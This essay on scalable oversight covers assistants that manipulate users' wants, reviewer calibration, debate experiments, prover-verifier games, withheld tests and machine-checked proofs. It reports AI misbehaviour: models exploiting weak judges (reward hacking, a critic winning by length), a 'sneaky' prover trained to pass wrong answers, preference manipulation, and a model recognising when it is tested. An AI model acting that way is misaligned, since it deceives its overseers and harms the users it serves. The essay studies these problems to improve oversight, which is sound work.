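The penalty in the simulation assumes that people's original wants, or the ones they would have developed anyway, deserve some weight, which isn't obvious. In an example from the 2024 paper, a woman called Alice with health problems asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might have learned to soothe her health worries, because that makes her happier than constant encouragement to eat well.

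Suppose the assistant could behave in one of three ways for a year, and that Alice would have relaxed her diet a little without it. The invented scores below, out of 10, show how well each behavior would serve her by three standards.

| What the assistant does | Her wants at the start | The wants she ends up with | The wants she would have had without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to order fast food | 9 | 5 | 4 |
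| Orders whatever she asks for | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Soothes her worries about her health | 1 | 9 | 6 |

If we judge the assistant by **what she wanted earlier**, it should keep refusing. That respects what she asked for, but it also prevents her from changing her mind for good reasons. If her doctor told her after six months that she no longer needed the diet, the assistant would still refuse.

This standard doesn't remove the incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him there against his new wishes.

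If we judge the assistant by what Alice wants later, it should soothe her, because she ends up content. But Alice at the start of the year would have been horrified. This standard can justify almost any influence that works. The paper compares it to ordinary RLHF, where an answer may already have swayed people by the time they rate it.

An alternative is to score each moment by what the person wants at that moment, but this also rewards manipulation if the interaction lasts long enough. In another of the paper's examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him a believer who wants more. The first exposure scores −100 because he dislikes it, and each later one scores +100, so the total is zero after the second exposure and positive from the third onward.

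If the assistant is judged by **what Alice would have wanted without it**, it should order whatever she asks for. This is the most attractive of the three standards, because it lets her change her own mind but gives the assistant no credit for changing it. However, nobody can observe what she would have wanted. A comparison with random suggestions is only a rough substitute, since a random feed shapes people's tastes too. What she would have wanted without the assistant may also be bad for her. If advertising would have drawn her back to fast food, the assistant should serve that craving under this standard, even though she had asked for help in resisting it.

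Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule, under which a system may act only in ways that every possible version of the person would prefer to having no system. Alice's assistant could probably remind her of a dentist's appointment, but it couldn't take sides about food. In Bob's case, the rule permits only leaving him alone. They compare eight standards in all and conclude that each either permits objectionable influence or rules out too much. They suspect that no perfect standard exists, but point out that people generally help each other in acceptable ways without one.

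### Doesn't all education and advice change people?

Teachers, doctors and friends also change what people want, often for the better, so changing someone's wants isn't always wrong. A music teacher who does it isn't as guilty as a manipulative recommender. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and say that influence may be the whole point of a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot. They also observe that good and bad influence can produce the same scores. Suppose Bob at first dislikes a difficult kind of music, rather than conspiracy theories, and comes to love it after one hearing. The scores would still be −100 and then +100, but few people would object.

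So the objection is right that a change in someone's wants is not a fault in itself. Whether it is one depends on facts that the scores leave out, especially how the change came about. A music student usually knows that the teacher is trying to change their taste and has agreed to it. The student can ask why a piece is good and disagree with the answer. The teacher also has no reason to prefer whichever taste is easiest to satisfy, whereas training a recommender on engagement favors that taste. These differences are matters of degree, since children don't choose to go to school and some teachers do push the music that is easiest to teach.

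But the objection doesn't make people's later approval better evidence, since the music student and the Bob who believes in conspiracy theories are both glad they changed. Asking people beforehand is more informative because the system hasn't yet changed what they want. Alice, for example, would presumably have refused if the assistant had told her that it planned to make her care less about her health. This test is too strict to be the only one, though, because many people would also have refused an education that they now value.

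## How can approval be made informative again?

Approval becomes more informative when people approve fewer wrong answers without approving fewer right ones. Developers can measure how often reviewers approve faulty work, or make sure reviewers hear the case against an answer. They can also train systems to give answers that are easier to check, and keep some tests secret. For a few kinds of question, they can replace approval with a mechanical check that a confident tone can't influence.

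### Calibrating the reviewers

A company can test how well its reviewers' approval distinguishes correct items from faulty ones by mixing items it already knows to be correct or faulty into their ordinary work. Suppose a bank adds 200 test files to the model recommendations that its loan officers review. The recommendation is sound in 100 of the files, and staff have planted a fault in the other 100, such as a payslip that doesn't match the stated income. The officers approve 92 of the sound files and 61 of the faulty ones.

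By the odds formula, an approval multiplies the odds that an item is sound by 92/61, or only about 1.5. If 70% of the model's recommendations are sound, 78% of the approved ones are. A rejection is better evidence, since only 32% of rejected recommendations are sound. With 100 sound and 100 unsound items, the true multiplier for an approval could plausibly be from 1.3 to 1.8.

The bank can then try remedies on more test files. The table gives invented results for two remedies, again assuming that 70% of recommendations are sound.

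| How officers review | Sound items approved | Faulty items approved | Multiplier | Approved items that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 92 of 100 | 61 of 100 | 1.5 | 78% |
| With instructions to be stricter | 75 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.5 | 78% |
| Without the model's explanations | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 3 | 87.5% |

Stricter officers reject more sound items as well as more faulty ones, so their approval is no more informative than before. Hiding the explanations halves the number of faulty items officers approve and leads them to reject only two more sound ones.

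The bank can also use known items to measure the acceptance rates it needs to estimate the model's overall accuracy from total approval. At the officers' original rates, a 3-point change in total approval moves this estimate by about 10 points. The bank has to keep planting known items because the rates may change whenever it updates the model or the officers get used to it.

The test files show how many faulty items the officers approve, but not why. The bank can check whether working with the model has changed the officers by giving the same files to reviewers who have never used it. If these newcomers approve 90 sound items and only 35 faulty ones, the regular officers have probably become less attentive or come to want something else, such as speed. If the newcomers also approve about 60 faulty items, the faults may be hard to see. A misleading explanation could fool newcomers too, so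 some of them should see the files without it. Newcomers may also differ from the officers in skill, so the bank would get the fairest comparison by randomly assigning officers to work with or without the model.

Faults that nobody could have seen at the time may show up later, once the bank knows which borrowers repaid. But the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, unless it lends to a small random sample of them. Some sound loans also default through bad luck. Reviewers who know that a borrower defaulted will tend to think the warning signs were obvious, so the bank should mix repaid and defaulted loans and hide the outcomes from the people looking for warning signs. A review of outcomes comes too late for a system whose first serious mistake could be a disaster.

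### Are planted faults like real ones?

Planted faults may be easier to notice than real ones. Staff can only plant faults they have thought of, whereas a system trained on approval tends to make the mistakes its raters missed. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the trained model's faulty code often passed the tests its judges wrote. The bank should therefore treat the multiplier of 1.5 as an upper limit. It can get closer to the true figure by planting real mistakes that were discovered later, or faults that another AI has designed to be hard to notice.

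A system may also recognise that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did, and auditing games face the same problem. This matters less when the bank is testing its officers, because staff can alter old recommendations without the model processing the altered files. But if officers can question the model while they decide, it might give different answers about a file that looks artificial. The bank could check for this by comparing the model's conversations about planted files with those about ordinary files.

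### Debate

Reviewers often miss a fault because the system that could point it out has no incentive to do so. Debate is meant to provide that incentive. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, a less capable judge picks one, and training rewards the winner. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case both systems would do best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible. Paired explanations for and against an answer use the same idea, but the two sides don't respond to each other.

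*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reports the most encouraging experiment with human judges. People chose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories that they weren't allowed to read. The AI debaters could read the story and quote from it, and software marked which quotes were genuine. Judges were right 88% of the time after three rounds of debate, 78% after hearing a single AI advocate, and 60% with neither. The single advocate argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. People who read the story would probably have scored at least 89%, so debate made up for nearly all the accuracy that judges lost by not reading it.

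Debate also seemed to make persuasive skill useful to judges. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues had each advocate write several arguments and kept the most persuasive one. This made judges less accurate when they heard a single advocate but more accurate in debates, because debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

But the debaters' only advantage over the judges was that they could read the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotes, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct. AI judges did worse when debaters couldn't use quotes. In most real disputes about an AI's answer, everyone can see the same evidence, and the difficulty is interpreting it.

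Debate has helped less in such cases. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker language models judge stronger ones on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Judges did better with debate than with a single advocate on all nine. But debate clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and even then the judge did better by reading the text.

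Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI. When the AI argued unopposed, the judge was as likely to accept its answer when it was wrong as when it was right, so acceptance carried no information. When an opponent argued back, the judge did slightly worse on the AI's right answers but much better on its wrong ones. An opponent is therefore worth adding wherever accepting an error does more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

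*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simpler arrangement, in which one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic reduced the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

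In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. In one of these pairings, Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts and found that the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test beforehand, with little effort, whether a critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

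### Does debate help people who can't look up the answer?

Results with human judges since 2024 have been weaker than Khan and colleagues' 88%. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and an invented language, and let them question a chatbot. They told participants that the chatbot was usually but not always right, and chose the questions so that its answer was right 75% of the time. Half the participants first read arguments for both possible answers. These participants were more accurate than the others when the chatbot was wrong, but the gain in overall accuracy, from 69% to 73%, was not statistically significant. People would have done at least as well by always accepting the chatbot's answer. In a further experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people research the AI's answers online, and they became more confident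 in those answers, even wrong ones.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) deliberately recruited participants so that about half had false beliefs about the topic. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who heard a single advocate instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

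The improvement is statistically significant, but the final score is modest, since guessing would give 50%. The debate group also started out worse than the other group, so some of its improvement may just be a return to the average. The 9-point gap between the two groups' final scores has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, because about 90 people judged the debates and 80 heard a single advocate. Another group read debates and improved from 52% to 63% before discussing them with other participants, but that improvement was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

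Combining people's answers helped more than letting them discuss the question. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion added nothing to what people had gained from reading. This fits the earlier point that several approvals are worth more than one only if they are independent.

AI judges are a less reliable substitute for people than developers might hope. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a better result for AI judges. Those that imitated particular people reached 78.5% accuracy on claims about COVID-19 after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

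Other evidence casts doubt on the assumption that truth is easier to defend. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were as persuasive for false claims as for true ones when people had little confidence in their initial answer. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead, but they were a minority, and 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. In a debate, an opponent can attack the false claim, which might restore truth's advantage. How much this helps probably depends on whether the judge can check the attack.

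### Training with an opponent

All these experiments used debate to judge answers from models that were already trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model at Google DeepMind. The model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model that didn't know the answers acted as judge and set its reward. When the judge saw only the solution, the rewards kept rising while the share of correct solutions began to fall, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When the same model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the solver's fell, the judge remained about as accurate at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones for much longer.

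Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model that the researchers trained on the correct answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which is the more useful result. When nobody knows the right answers to a task, developers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic also needed a limit of 150 words. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation by default. They acknowledge that a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a real error properly. Adding a critic removes the reward for hiding faults, but the critic can learn to persuade the judge of faults that don't exist.

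### Training answers to be checkable

Instead of adding an opponent at the moment of judgment, developers can train a model to write answers in which a mistake would be easy to spot. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with primary-school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored them. Training went in rounds:

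1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, training rewards correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it rewards incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes the prover's latest solutions, so it learns to see through the latest tricks, and the next round begins.

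The helpful solutions became more accurate, and contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them faster and more accurately in later rounds, even though the training used no human judgments. The contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over time, but that result comes from a pilot study whose design Kirchner and colleagues describe as flawed. A sneaky prover might still be a good source of planted faults for calibrating reviewers, since its errors are the kind that get past a checker.

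Training a model to give checkable answers sacrifices some accuracy. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for correct answers, it solved more problems than the helpful prover did, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and contractors judged them less accurately. The researchers call the helpful prover's loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". Letting a model reason in any form and then write a separate proof for people to check might avoid this loss.

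The method is also limited to problems with known answers, at least during training. It worked only when the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used in training. A verifier about a ten-thousandth of the prover's size made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not get harder to fool. A checkable solution also doesn't explain the system that wrote it. People can confirm that each step follows without learning how the model found the steps or what it would do with a different problem.

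### Withheld tests

Critch and Krueger support their advice to withhold some safety checks from developers by comparing it to training an image classifier. Researchers keep some images out of the training data because a classifier may do well on familiar images without having learned anything general. Likewise, when a system passes a check its developers have never run, the result is better evidence about the system and about how careful the developers were with everything else.

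Publishing a check also helps every developer find faults early, so Critch and Krueger see a real choice about which checks to publish. They would save the unpublished ones for the final decision on whether to deploy.

Withheld tests lose their value if developers can keep resubmitting their systems. Suppose an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and its developer submits 20 slightly different versions. If each version's chance is independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even though nobody saw the questions. Examiners can prevent this by limiting attempts or writing new tests each time.

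Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a test is any good. An examiner could deal with this by publishing each test after its last use. But a system can still recognise a test that its developers have never seen, so examiners also need to make their tests resemble ordinary use.

### Machine-checked proofs

Some results need nobody's approval because a computer can check them completely. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks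 (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

People can be confident in this result without having read the proof. Suppose a checker accepts every valid proof and one invalid proof in a million. By the odds formula, its acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by a million, compared with 1.5 for the bank's officers. A proof's style and its author's fame don't affect whether the checker accepts it. People's confidence also passes Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust, in which researchers make a system worse and see whether people's trust falls. If someone removed a necessary step from the proof, the checker would reject it and mathematicians would stop believing it.

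People now have much less to trust. They still have to rely on the checking software, but not on Claude, Alpöge or a tired referee. Critch and Krueger call this software the trusted computing base and cite work arguing that it can be very small. Someone also has to confirm that the formula at the top of the proof expresses the Riemann hypothesis, because the checker would also accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement. That still takes human judgment, but about a short statement and its definitions instead of 17 million lines.

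None of this gives anyone an understanding of the proof. A mathematician who knows only that the checker accepted it can't say which ideas make it work or whether it would still hold if an assumption changed. They know even less about Claude, because the proof doesn't show how Claude found it or how reliable Claude is on questions that no computer can check.

Critch and Krueger want similar proofs about AI systems, because some properties are too dangerous to test by experiment, such as whether a system will overthrow human society once deployed. Engineers test the parts of a bridge, but they also use physics to calculate what loads it will bear. Researchers can already prove some narrow facts about neural networks, such as limits on how much a small change in the input can alter the output.

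But a proof covers only what someone has stated formally. A bank might prove that changing an applicant's postcode alone never changes its model's decision. That proof would be more reliable than the approval of any number of auditors. It would not prove that the model is fair, because the model could still penalise the same neighbourhoods through other facts about their residents, and people disagree about what fairness requires. Critch and Krueger expect that researchers may need better models of how people think, what they believe and how they coordinate before they can state formally that a powerful system is safe for society.
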